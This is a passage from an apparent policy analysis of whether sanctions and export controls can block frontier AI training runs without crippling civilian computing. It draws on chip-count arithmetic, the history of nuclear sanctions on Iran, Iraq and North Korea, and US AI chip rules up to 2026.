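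Engineers who already have the skills can switch to frontier work almost as quickly as chips can. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips working together for a shopping site could probably join a frontier project within weeks, whereas training a new one takes years. A few people can also greatly increase what a given stock of chips achieves. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which was invented using about as much data and computing power as researchers already had. A state short of chips would therefore have a strong reason to move its best engineers out of civilian firms, and measures against those engineers would also hurt the firms.

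### How many chips must sanctions remove?

If chips are easy to switch, sanctioning states might try to keep the total too small for a frontier run. How much civilian computing that would cost depends mainly on how many chips the country has. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = C / (p × u × t)

where C is the number of operations in the run, p is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. For 5 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40% utilisation over 100 days, this gives

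5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

A hypothetical country with 2 million H100s would need about 7% of them for the run. If the government gave its project priority access to the chips, sanctions would have to eliminate about 93% of the stock before the run became impossible, and until then only other users would lose chips.

If the country lost half its chips, a million would remain. The project would still have its 145,000, while everyone else would drop from 1,855,000 to 855,000, a cut of 54%. If the country lost 90%, other users would have 55,000 chips, 97% fewer than before, and the project would still be on schedule.

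The calculation assumes that:

- the project consists of one successful run, with no experiments or failed attempts;
- the run has to finish in 100 days;
- all 2 million chips work, and the project can connect as many as it needs;
- the government can take any chips it wants without delay;
- no new chips arrive, whether from smugglers or from factories at home.

The result changes a great deal with the size of the stock.

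| H100s in the country | Share the run needs | Share sanctions must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 500,000 | 29% | 71% |
| 1 million | 14% | 86% |
| 2 million | 7% | 93% |
| 5 million | 3% | 97% |
| 10 million | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Sanctions could stop a country with 150,000 chips from doing the 100-day run by removing about 4% of them. A country with fewer than 145,000 couldn't do the run anyway, so the sanctioning states would only have to prevent it from getting more chips. The claim that denial must ruin civilian computing is therefore strong for a large AI economy such as China or the United States, but weak for a state that has just begun to buy chips.

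The other assumptions matter too. The next table keeps the stock at 2 million and changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Chips needed | Share sanctions must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 93% |
| The project can take a year | 40,000 | 98% |
| Utilisation is 20% | 290,000 | 86% |
| Experiments in the same 100 days use three times as much computing as the final run | 580,000 | 71% |
| The run uses only 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 99.99% |

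A government that is willing to wait needs fewer chips, so sanctions that limit the number of chips are better at slowing a project than stopping it. But a project that has to find its own methods must run experiments, which bring its total computing far above what its final run uses. Sanctions could therefore cripple it while civilian users still had some chips left.

The last row uses the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which a university with 300 H100s could reach in a little over three months. Clusters that can reach that limit are neither few nor very large, and a coalition that relied on chips being scarce would have to take nearly every AI chip in the country. The counter-evidence about cluster size holds only if the forbidden training runs are close to today's frontier. A lower limit gives more warning, as with uranium enrichment, but more of the civilian economy could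 cross it.

Export controls alone would also take a long time to produce such losses, because they stop new deliveries but leave installed chips in place. If a fifth of the remaining chips went out of service each year and nobody replaced them, the 2 million would take nearly 12 years to fall to 145,000. Civilian users would feel the shortage from the first year. A country that could make some of its own chips might never have that few.

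### Can a government really put its project first?

The example depends on the government's power to take chips from their owners. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), gives some reason to think the government has this power. Kot argues that governments can more easily press private firms to divert technology to military use when those firms are more subordinate to the state. He traces how China's system moved in that direction and how American officials, who found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones, shifted from controls on particular users to restrictions on the whole country.

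Kot acknowledges that the thesis covers only one pair of countries. It also deals more with how Washington judged Chinese firms than with how fast those firms could hand over a computing cluster. But a state can get priority access to computing without China's economic system. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders. Where the law gives no such power, a government can still outbid its own citizens for computing time.

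Firms might resist a government's attempt to divert their chips. A bank that depended on AI to approve payments would lobby hard against losing its chips, and a government that relied on the bank might listen. The more essential AI becomes, the more a government harms itself by diverting chips from civilian use. Most users now use AI for only a few tasks, so such resistance would probably be mild. Shallow adoption therefore limits the harm that sanctions do to civilians, but also makes it easier for a government to take civilian chips.

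Uranium enrichment does no better on this test. Enriching enough uranium for one simple bomb takes less than 4% of the yearly work of a plant that fuels one large reactor. If such a plant lost nine-tenths of its capacity, its owner could still enrich enough for two bombs a year, leaving the reactor without fuel. But the reactor's operator can buy fuel abroad. Sanctions could empty a country's data centres without cutting off civilian AI users only if those users had a similar foreign supply, such as access to models running in other countries.

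## Did sanctions on nuclear programmes stay narrow?

Sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme did not stay narrow, even though uranium enrichment is a clearly bounded technology. In December 2006, the UN Security Council banned the sale of centrifuge equipment to Iran and froze the assets of a short list of people and firms. By July 2012, the European Union had banned Iranian oil, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled the payments for it. Sanctions can therefore grow into something close to economic warfare even when the technology has a clear boundary. That weakens the fifth step of the argument, but dual use may still make the growth worse, and the evidence from Iran, Iraq and North Korea differs on how much.

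### Iran: from centrifuge parts to oil

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1737 after Iran ignored its demand to suspend enrichment. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The resolution relied on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list and dual-use list, along with a list of missile goods. Governments had to block nearly everything on the trigger list. For goods on the dual-use list or on no list, each government had to judge whether a sale would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water projects, and stop it if so. If Iran could still buy a listed item, the exporting government needed the right to check where and how Iran used it. A committee of Council members could approve exceptions, including for food, farming and medicine.

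The ban left out equipment for light-water reactors, the most common type, and low-enriched uranium already assembled into fuel for them. Russia was building such a reactor at Bushehr, and the plant began supplying the Iranian grid in September 2011, when sanctions were already much harsher than in 2006. So the distinction between enriching uranium and running a reactor lasted, but it didn't protect the rest of the economy from sanctions.

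| Date | Imposed by | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | UN | Nuclear and missile goods; assets of named people and firms |
| March 2007 | UN | Iranian arms exports; assets of Bank Sepah |
| March 2008 | UN | A call for vigilance over Iranian banks, especially two large ones |
| June 2010 | UN | Heavy weapons; more banks and companies, including parts of the national shipping line |
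| July 2010 | US and EU | Petrol sales to Iran (US); equipment for its oil and gas industry (EU) |
| December 2011 | US | Foreign banks dealing with Iran's central bank, including over oil |
| January to July 2012 | EU | Iranian crude oil; tanker insurance; the central bank's assets |

Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, was the last big step at the UN. It passed by 12 votes to 2 and included measures against 41 newly named people and entities, according to the United Nations (2010). According to Crail, writing for the Arms Control Association, its binding measures were aimed mainly at the nuclear and missile programmes, while the Council only called for wider ones on finance and shipping. A White House fact sheet highlighted two of the broader passages. One noted a potential link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, and the other urged vigilance over every Iranian bank.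 The resolution also noted that petrochemical plants need much of the same equipment as some sensitive nuclear work.

The UN never banned Iranian oil. The United States and the EU imposed their own bans, citing the oil's link to nuclear funding. Russia and China could veto sanctions in the Security Council, but they had no veto over US or EU sanctions.

The oil measures had a large effect. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put Iran's crude exports at 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011, 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million over the first nine months of 2013. Oil export revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to $69 billion in 2012, according to EIA estimates in Oil & Gas Journal (2013). The EU's insurance ban also affected Iran's Asian customers, which were not subject to the EU's oil embargo but had to halt imports for a time because they could not insure the tankers, according to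 an EIA analysis in The Maritime Executive (2013).

UPI (2013) described the purpose of these sanctions as limiting revenue that could finance the nuclear programme, which on its face is denial, but their main force must have been coercive. A government can fund its nuclear programme before anything else, just as it could give an AI project priority for its chips. If the programme cost, say, $1 billion a year, Iran's reduced oil revenue in 2012 would still have covered it 69 times over, although sanctions also trapped some of that money in foreign accounts. The embargo can hardly have made enrichment unaffordable, so its pressure must have fallen mainly on everything else the government wanted to pay for.

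Coercion was already an aim before 2012. In the preamble to Resolution 1737, the Council said it wanted both to "persuade" Iran to comply and to "constrain" its development of sensitive technologies. Most of the measures at that stage were suited to constraining Iran, and China's representative could call them limited and reversible. The oil embargo was suited mainly to persuading Iran to comply.

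Dual use contributed little to the biggest step, the oil embargo, which would have been just as attractive if centrifuge parts had no civilian uses. It probably mattered more for the sanctions on banks and shipping companies. A front company can order a vacuum pump and say that it is for a dairy, and officials who can't catch the order may instead sanction the bank that handles the payment or the company that ships the pump.

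### The sanctions return

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and most of these sanctions ended in January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany gave notice that Iran was breaking its commitments. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, this meant the UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

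The EU restored its own measures two days later. CDE Almería's *Council reimposes restrictive measures to Iran* lists bans on buying Iranian crude oil, gas and petrochemicals, and a freeze on the central bank's assets. Some of the measures implement UN decisions and others are the EU's own additions, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The EU reimposes nuclear related sanctions on Iran*. Some of the EU's bans cover everyday industrial supplies. Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3* mentions graphite, raw or semi-finished aluminium and steel, and business-planning software designed for industries including finance and construction. Dual use probably did widen the sanctions here, since centrifuges, missiles and many factories all need special metals. Dual use can't explain the bans on gold and diamonds, which are ways to store and move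 money.

Governments disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are still in force. Russia and China say they expired in October 2025, along with the resolution behind the nuclear deal. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions still bound every member state. The UN committee in charge of the sanctions had not met since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

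American pressure has continued to widen. In late November 2026, the Treasury imposed sanctions on about two dozen money changers and front companies, some of them in Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The Israeli news site Davar described this as part of an effort to isolate Iran from the world economy. By then, the United States and Iran had been at war for months. In early December, Iran accused the US Navy of blocking its ports and stopping exports of oil and other goods, the Indian news site ETV Bharat reported. A wartime blockade is poor evidence about sanctions on a nuclear programme, because countries at war have other reasons to weaken an enemy's economy.

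### Iraq: $5 billion of goods on hold

To get Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion. The only exceptions were medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. The Council didn't tie the embargo to the destruction of Iraq's long-range missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons until April 1991, after the Gulf War. Dual use therefore can't explain why the embargo was so broad at first, though it helps to explain why the Council found it so hard to narrow.

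From December 1996, the Oil for Food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend some of the proceeds on civilian goods. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how a purchase worked. Iraq agreed a contract with a foreign supplier, and the supplier's government sent the contract to the UN programme office in New York. The office could approve goods on a fast-track list, mostly food, medicine and other humanitarian supplies. Other contracts went to a committee of all 15 Security Council members, any one of which could put a contract on hold. A single doubtful item held up the rest of its contract. About 60 American officials checked items that might help Iraq's armed forces, and the United States placed around 90% of the holds.

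By April 2002, more than 2,100 contracts worth $5.1 billion were on hold, compared with more than $23 billion approved since the programme began. GAO gives these examples:

- water trucks worth $34 million, pending details of their composition and how much weight they could bear;
- oil-well equipment worth $9.2 million, which included detonators and explosive charges;
- tyre-making equipment and insecticides worth $1.5 million, which included restricted dual-use chemicals.

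Officials were presumably concerned that a truck chassis strong enough for a large water tank might also carry a missile. Nobody could easily check how the trucks were used once they arrived. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and the 158 UN observers who remained did not track every item to its final use. An official worried about missile launchers therefore had little reason to let the trucks through.

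In May 2002, the Security Council tried to narrow the controls with the Goods Review List. Until then, it had banned everything it had not explicitly allowed. Now Iraq could import any non-military goods that were not on the list, which ran to about 300 pages and included certain computers, lasers and telecommunications equipment. The sanctions committee would review only the listed items in a contract, so the rest could go ahead. The list came from an American plan to allow freer civilian trade in exchange for more help from other countries in keeping arms and weapons technology out of Iraq (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The Council adopted the part that eased civilian trade, but GAO noted that the new arrangement did nothing about smuggling.

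Out of caution, the committee had held up many applications for goods that were not on the list. When the new procedures began, 2,202 applications worth more than $5.4 billion were on hold. Four months later, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002), inspectors had reassessed 1,847 of them and found that 760, worth just over $1 billion, contained nothing on the list. The UN then approved these, releasing medicines, water-treatment equipment, generators, pumps and vehicles. Only 83 contained listed goods. Another 1,006, worth $3.33 billion, were still waiting for suppliers to provide more information.

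About 90% of the held applications that had been decided contained no listed goods. The undecided ones were probably harder cases, so the final share may have been lower. Even so, more than $1 billion of trade in the same goods resumed after officials changed the procedure. The old procedure banned goods by default, gave each committee member a veto and allowed one item to stop a whole contract, so it blocked far more trade than dual use required.

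Even under the narrower controls, some approved goods did not reach Iraq. By the end of October 2002, the programme had approved contracts worth $2.98 billion that it could not pay for, largely because Iraq was exporting less oil. The list also soon grew. That December, the Council adjusted it again and asked for normal consumption rates for certain chemicals and medicines, so that officials could spot unusually large orders. Russia abstained, complaining that the changes affected more than dual-use goods, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme*.

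Dual use did more to broaden sanctions in Iraq than in Iran, but the Iraqi case doesn't isolate the effect of controls on enrichment. The listed goods that inspectors found were mostly heavy vehicles, along with veterinary vaccines, respirators and corrosion-resistant pumps. Many of these raise concerns about missiles or about chemical and biological weapons, which need much more ordinary ingredients than a centrifuge plant does. Iraq gives some support to the argument about AI, because the controls held up more civilian trade when a weapon's supplies were harder to separate from civilian goods.

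### North Korea: from weapons goods to coal

The first UN sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006 covered major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods and the assets of people in the weapons programmes. In March 2016, after a fourth test, the Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal and iron but allowed sales for people's livelihoods that did not fund the weapons programmes. This exception depended on what North Korea did with the money, which a Chinese buyer could hardly know. China bought more North Korean coal that year than the year before. In November, the Council replaced the exception with an annual cap, and in August 2017 it banned the coal exports altogether. In September it banned textile exports and capped sales of refined fuel to North Korea at 2 million barrels a year. In December it cut the fuel cap to 500,000 barrels and banned sales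 of industrial machinery and most metals to the country. Russia and China voted for all of these measures, so their seats on the Council don't guarantee narrow sanctions. Dual use may have contributed to the bans on machinery and metals, and the armed forces use fuel too, but it explains almost nothing about the bans on coal and textiles, which the Council imposed because those exports earned North Korea money.

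### Why the sanctions widened

Evasion gave the sanctioning states a reason to keep adding targets. In Iran's case, they moved from the parts to the companies that shipped them and the banks that paid for them, and later to money changers in other countries. A US Treasury analysis, also reported by Davar, identified about $15 billion of transactions linked to Iran's shadow banking network between January 2025 and August 2026. Dual-use parts make evasion easier because a buyer can claim an innocent use for them. But oil smugglers evade sanctions without that excuse, and most of the recent American effort targets Iran's ability to trade at all.

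Evasion had a different effect in Iraq, where the embargo was already almost total. GAO estimated that Iraq earned $6.6 billion illegally from oil smuggling and surcharges between 1997 and 2001. Neighbouring states were reluctant to stop a trade that brought them oil at a third to two-thirds off the market price, and a British proposal to compensate them for tougher enforcement failed. As support for the embargo fell, the Council narrowed its controls on civilian goods and did not address the smuggling. Evasion can therefore lead to narrower sanctions if the alternative is losing the coalition.

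Sanctions spread to oil, coal and textiles mostly because their aim shifted towards coercion. Governments wanted leverage, so they targeted the other side's largest sources of income. A coalition that failed to stop a frontier AI programme by withholding chips could widen its sanctions for the same reason, even if it could separate frontier chips from ordinary ones.

Banks and suppliers also widened the sanctions by refusing trade that was still legal, which lawyers call over-compliance. A bank may earn very little from a payment for medicine but can lose an enormous amount if it makes a mistake. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. For many banks, it is sensible to refuse every Iranian customer. Resolution 1929 had already encouraged this by asking governments to be vigilant about all Iranian banks,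 because it is unclear how much vigilance is enough.

In an interim order of October 2018, the International Court of Justice observed that American sanctions exempted food and medical supplies in principle, but that Iranians seemed to be having more trouble getting them. UN experts on North Korea reported similar problems in 2019. Aid agencies had lost their banking channel into the country, and fewer foreign suppliers were willing to sell to them.

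Dual use adds to over-compliance in the sale of industrial goods. Under the 2006 rules on Iran, selling even an unlisted pump could be illegal if it would help the enrichment programme, so a cautious manufacturer might stop selling pumps to Iran altogether. But a bank that avoids Iranian customers will turn away sellers of medicine as well as sellers of pumps. Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, in 2019 to help European firms trade lawfully with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

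## Can controls on AI chips spare ordinary computing?

The US government controls AI chips much as the nuclear dual-use list controls frequency converters. It sets a performance threshold, requires a licence to export faster chips to listed destinations, and makes exceptions for some small or consumer purchases. But a centrifuge needs about the same motor current as it did decades ago, so officials can keep the same limit on converters. Ordinary computers keep getting faster, so a fixed limit on speed will eventually cover them too.

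### Computer limits in the 1990s

The United States ran into this problem with whole computers. Its rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In September 1993, the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1995, it announced that military buyers in countries such as China and Russia would need a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers only for those above 7,000.

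Ordinary computers soon reached the limit again. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple advertised this by showing it surrounded by tanks. That year, the government announced a civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS. After smaller increases, the limit reached 85,000 in early 2001 and 190,000 in early 2002, 27 times the 1995 limit.

*Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, supplied much of the basis for the 1995 change. Goodman and Wolcott updated it with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They argued that controls on fast computers rest on these premises:

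- some problems important to national security can't be solved, or can be solved only badly, without such computers;
- countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems;
- the computers have features that make effective control possible.

A threshold for controls must be high enough that officials can keep track of the machines above it, and low enough to cover the machines that the military work requires. Desktop computers sold by thousands of dealers are very hard to track, so the lowest workable threshold rises as desktops improve. No threshold works if that minimum rises above the highest level that still covers the military's machines.

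*Building on the Basics* concluded that some computer systems were already beyond effective control. According to GAO's summary, limits below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual, hurt the credibility of export controls and burden a vital part of the computer industry. Some critics later attacked this and other reviews behind the new limits, but the technology's rapid advance was hard to dispute. On releasing the 1998 update, the Commerce Department reported that the technology was evolving "at an astounding rate", and the government drew on the update when it raised the limits in 1999.

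Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by connecting several of them. The Congressional Research Service counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer, along with the purpose-built supercomputer. AI developers routinely connect many chips, so any limit on a single chip has the same weakness.

### Slower chips for China

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covered computers containing these chips, and chips that foreign factories made with American technology. A later BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), describes the aim of the controls as limiting China's ability to threaten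 US security, including through AI that helps design weapons and plan military operations.

Under the threshold, a chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on a performance scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The scale multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800.

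The link-speed test spared gaming cards, which have little need for fast links to other chips. It also spared the A800 and H800, data-centre chips that Nvidia made for China. These calculated as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia had deliberately given them slower links, so they needed no licence.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI as the controlled ones. It replaced the old limits with new ones based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is essentially the old performance scale with a clearer definition, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections to other chips.

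The density test blocked another workaround. Ten small chips, each with a TPP of 1,600, together offer about as much raw performance as one H100, and a limit of 4,800 per chip would let all ten through. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 faced the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. Milder controls covered weaker data-centre chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models.

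BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. For most of these countries, it would normally approve applications unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under an arms embargo.

The 2023 rule also exempted consumer chips, meaning those neither designed nor marketed for data centres, if their TPP was below 4,800. Exporters could send faster consumer chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for the government to object. The limit affected at least one popular product, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which was then its fastest gaming card and has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card that falls just under the limit.

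Companies asked BIS how the rule treated other civilian products. BIS replied that routers, DNA sequencers and network-security appliances did not count as computers under the rule. It refused to exempt civilian computers that contained only one controlled chip, because exporters could then hide controlled chips inside larger products. One commenter worried that a separate control on supercomputers could stop a shipment of ordinary laptops if somebody used them in a supercomputer. BIS answered that the rule defined a supercomputer precisely, as a system able to do at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within a limited space. A control on use can still apply to ordinary goods, but only when they are bound for a few sites.

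Another commenter warned that small firms would not understand such detailed rules and would refuse legal sales to be safe, as banks did with Iran. BIS disagreed that the rules were so hard to follow, but acknowledged that focused controls can be more complex than a ban on a whole country. It had chosen focused controls to avoid harming civilian trade, even though China's policy of merging civilian and military technology made purely civilian buyers harder to identify.

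### Memory and factories

The limits so far measured how fast a chip calculates. A large model also needs data supplied fast enough to keep the processor busy, and AI chips usually rely on high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, for this. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, earlier controls concentrated on processors and left this memory underregulated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to it that December, along with more chipmaking machines and software. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones.

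The new control on high-bandwidth memory had little effect on phones and ordinary laptops, which use other kinds of memory. It did affect civilian AI, because high-bandwidth memory matters for running models as well as training them. The control covered only memory sold separately, so Nvidia's H20, a chip already on sale with plenty of fast memory, remained legal. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400.

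In January 2025, BIS required chip packaging firms, and factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to get a licence for certain advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, unless they could show by an approved route that they did not need one. It did so because a customer could misstate how fast its chip would be, or have another firm package several pieces of silicon into a faster product. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of chips that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

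This change of default resembles the procedure that delayed medicines and water pumps bound for Iraq, which blocked goods until someone cleared them. BIS tried to avoid similar delays by approving trusted chip designers and packaging firms in advance, so officials would not have to examine every order. The burden then falls mainly on new or little-known designers, some of whom will be making chips for cars or cameras.

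### A licence for the whole world

The same week, the outgoing Biden administration published the broadest rule of the series. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. This was a further response to Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced models, but not those of models anyone could download.

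BIS then exempted much of the trade it had just covered. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could generally keep buying without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain rules. An existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres now applied almost everywhere outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, so gaming cards could still go to most of the world. The rule did not change the restrictions on China.

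Buyers in countries that were neither allied nor embargoed got an exception for small orders. Each could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers stayed within that total, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS. The exporter also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

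An exception of this size would have covered nearly every university and most companies. An American university with 300 H100s, for example, has less than a fifth of one year's allowance. But the exception applied only to chips that the exporter sent directly to the buyer. Small organisations often buy their servers from distributors, so they would have had to find another supplier or apply for a licence.

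Larger orders counted toward each country's allocation of roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A company that met strict security conditions could buy more outside that allocation. The table compares these limits with frontier training, based on the earlier example of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed and the assumption that one project gets the whole amount.

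| Limit in the January 2025 rule | TPP | H100s | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 23 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 290 days |
| The same country, if its government gives security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 145 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 1 year |
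| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 45 days |

The allowance for an approved company was to grow eightfold in two years. BIS based it on the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need, minus about 12 months of growth. The rule announced these increases in advance, whereas in the 1990s the government raised its computer limits only after ordinary machines threatened to overtake them. A limit meant to keep others behind the frontier can keep rising like this because the frontier advances too.

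A limit on absolute capability can't rise in the same way. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which a buyer with 1,700 H100s could reach in 17 days. A coalition enforcing the treaty would have to cut the exception for small orders to a small fraction of 1,700 chips, and many more ordinary buyers would then need licences.

BIS had concluded that even a few advanced chips could help China's armed forces and intelligence services, so it never offered China an exception for small orders. Such an exception therefore suits a policy against giant training runs much better than one against military AI.

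American chipmakers thought the rule was still far too broad. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) rejected the agency's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. It said the controls applied to mainstream products for data centres and consumers, and to older, less advanced chips already in use around the world. SIA's members had sales to lose, and the exception for consumer chips was wider than SIA implied. Its point about older chips is stronger. The 4,800 limit dated from 2022 and covered Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, so a company buying a five-year-old data-centre chip could still be subject to licensing.

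### Sales to China resume

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this rule, so the rule's exceptions were never tested in practice. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until 16 November 2026, according to The Standard's *US to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The US government tightened and then loosened its controls on China over the same period. In April 2025, it began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell the H20 there. That summer, it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

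A bigger relaxation came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse any application to send the most powerful data-centre chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Exporters still needed a licence, but the TPP at which they could expect a refusal rose more than fourfold, from 4,800 to 21,000.

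The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders because of the sale;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance;
- the buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
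- the sale must not break the existing bans on military and other prohibited users.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. The number of applications is a poor measure of the number of chips, since a single application can cover thousands.

None of these conditions distinguishes a hospital from a frontier developer. BIS would look for military users and hidden customers, but a Chinese company could apply for H200s to train a very large model on the same terms as a bank applying for them to detect fraud. Chinese civilian users could get more chips only because frontier developers could get them too, so if the government had been trying to stop frontier training, this would be the leaky kind of sanction described in the fourth step of the argument.

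The new policy applied to exports from the United States to buyers in China, but BIS's default was still to refuse licences for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. In November 2026, it tightened its restrictions on those operations with a rule on remote access to chips, which also required licences for five more countries. The same day, President Trump called sales of less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

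### Which users did the rules spare?

Until January 2025, each major rule covered more chips, components or countries than the last, and BIS could usually point to a real workaround as the reason. The government then abandoned the broadest rule and relaxed the limits on China itself. Politics explains this reversal better than technology does, since training chips were no easier to tell from chips for running models in 2026 than in 2022. Workarounds push a government to widen chip controls, but it can resist that pressure if it cares more about something else, such as sales.

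Throughout, the rules left phones, ordinary laptops and most gaming cards alone, even in China. Even at its strictest, the exception for consumer chips affected only the fastest cards. On this evidence, a government can cut off a country's supply of advanced AI chips without imposing anything close to an electronics embargo.

That success depends partly on how a company designs and markets its chips. A data centre can run AI on gaming cards, but they have less memory and slower links than chips made for AI, so they are a poor substitute in a large cluster. If consumer chips become good enough for large-scale training, BIS will have to choose between raising the limit and restricting more ordinary buyers, as it did in the 1990s. The RTX 4090 was an early case, which Nvidia resolved by selling a slower card.

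The controls hurt ordinary users of AI much more than ordinary users of computers. A Chinese hospital that wanted H100s in 2024 faced the same presumption of refusal as a developer planning a frontier model, because the limits were based on the chip's performance and took little account of how a civilian buyer would use it. The hospital could still buy a weaker chip, rent computing power or use a finished model over the internet, so the harm fell well short of economic warfare.

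## Can cloud computing be denied for frontier training alone?

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s in 2024 could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Renting should suit targeted sanctions, because a cloud provider can close one customer's account without affecting the others. But the provider can single out frontier training only if it knows who the customer is and what the chips are being used for. American rules have only recently begun to address who is renting, and they contain very little about how the chips are used.

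### How renting gets around a chip control

A cloud provider fills a data centre with servers and sells time on them. The customer opens an account, chooses how many chips to rent and for how long, and sends its program and data over the internet. The chips run the program and return the results, which may include the parameters of a newly trained model. The chips stay in the data centre, and the provider still owns them.

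Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border or change hands. A provider that sells computing power ships nothing to the user, so BIS had advised that such sales fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it.

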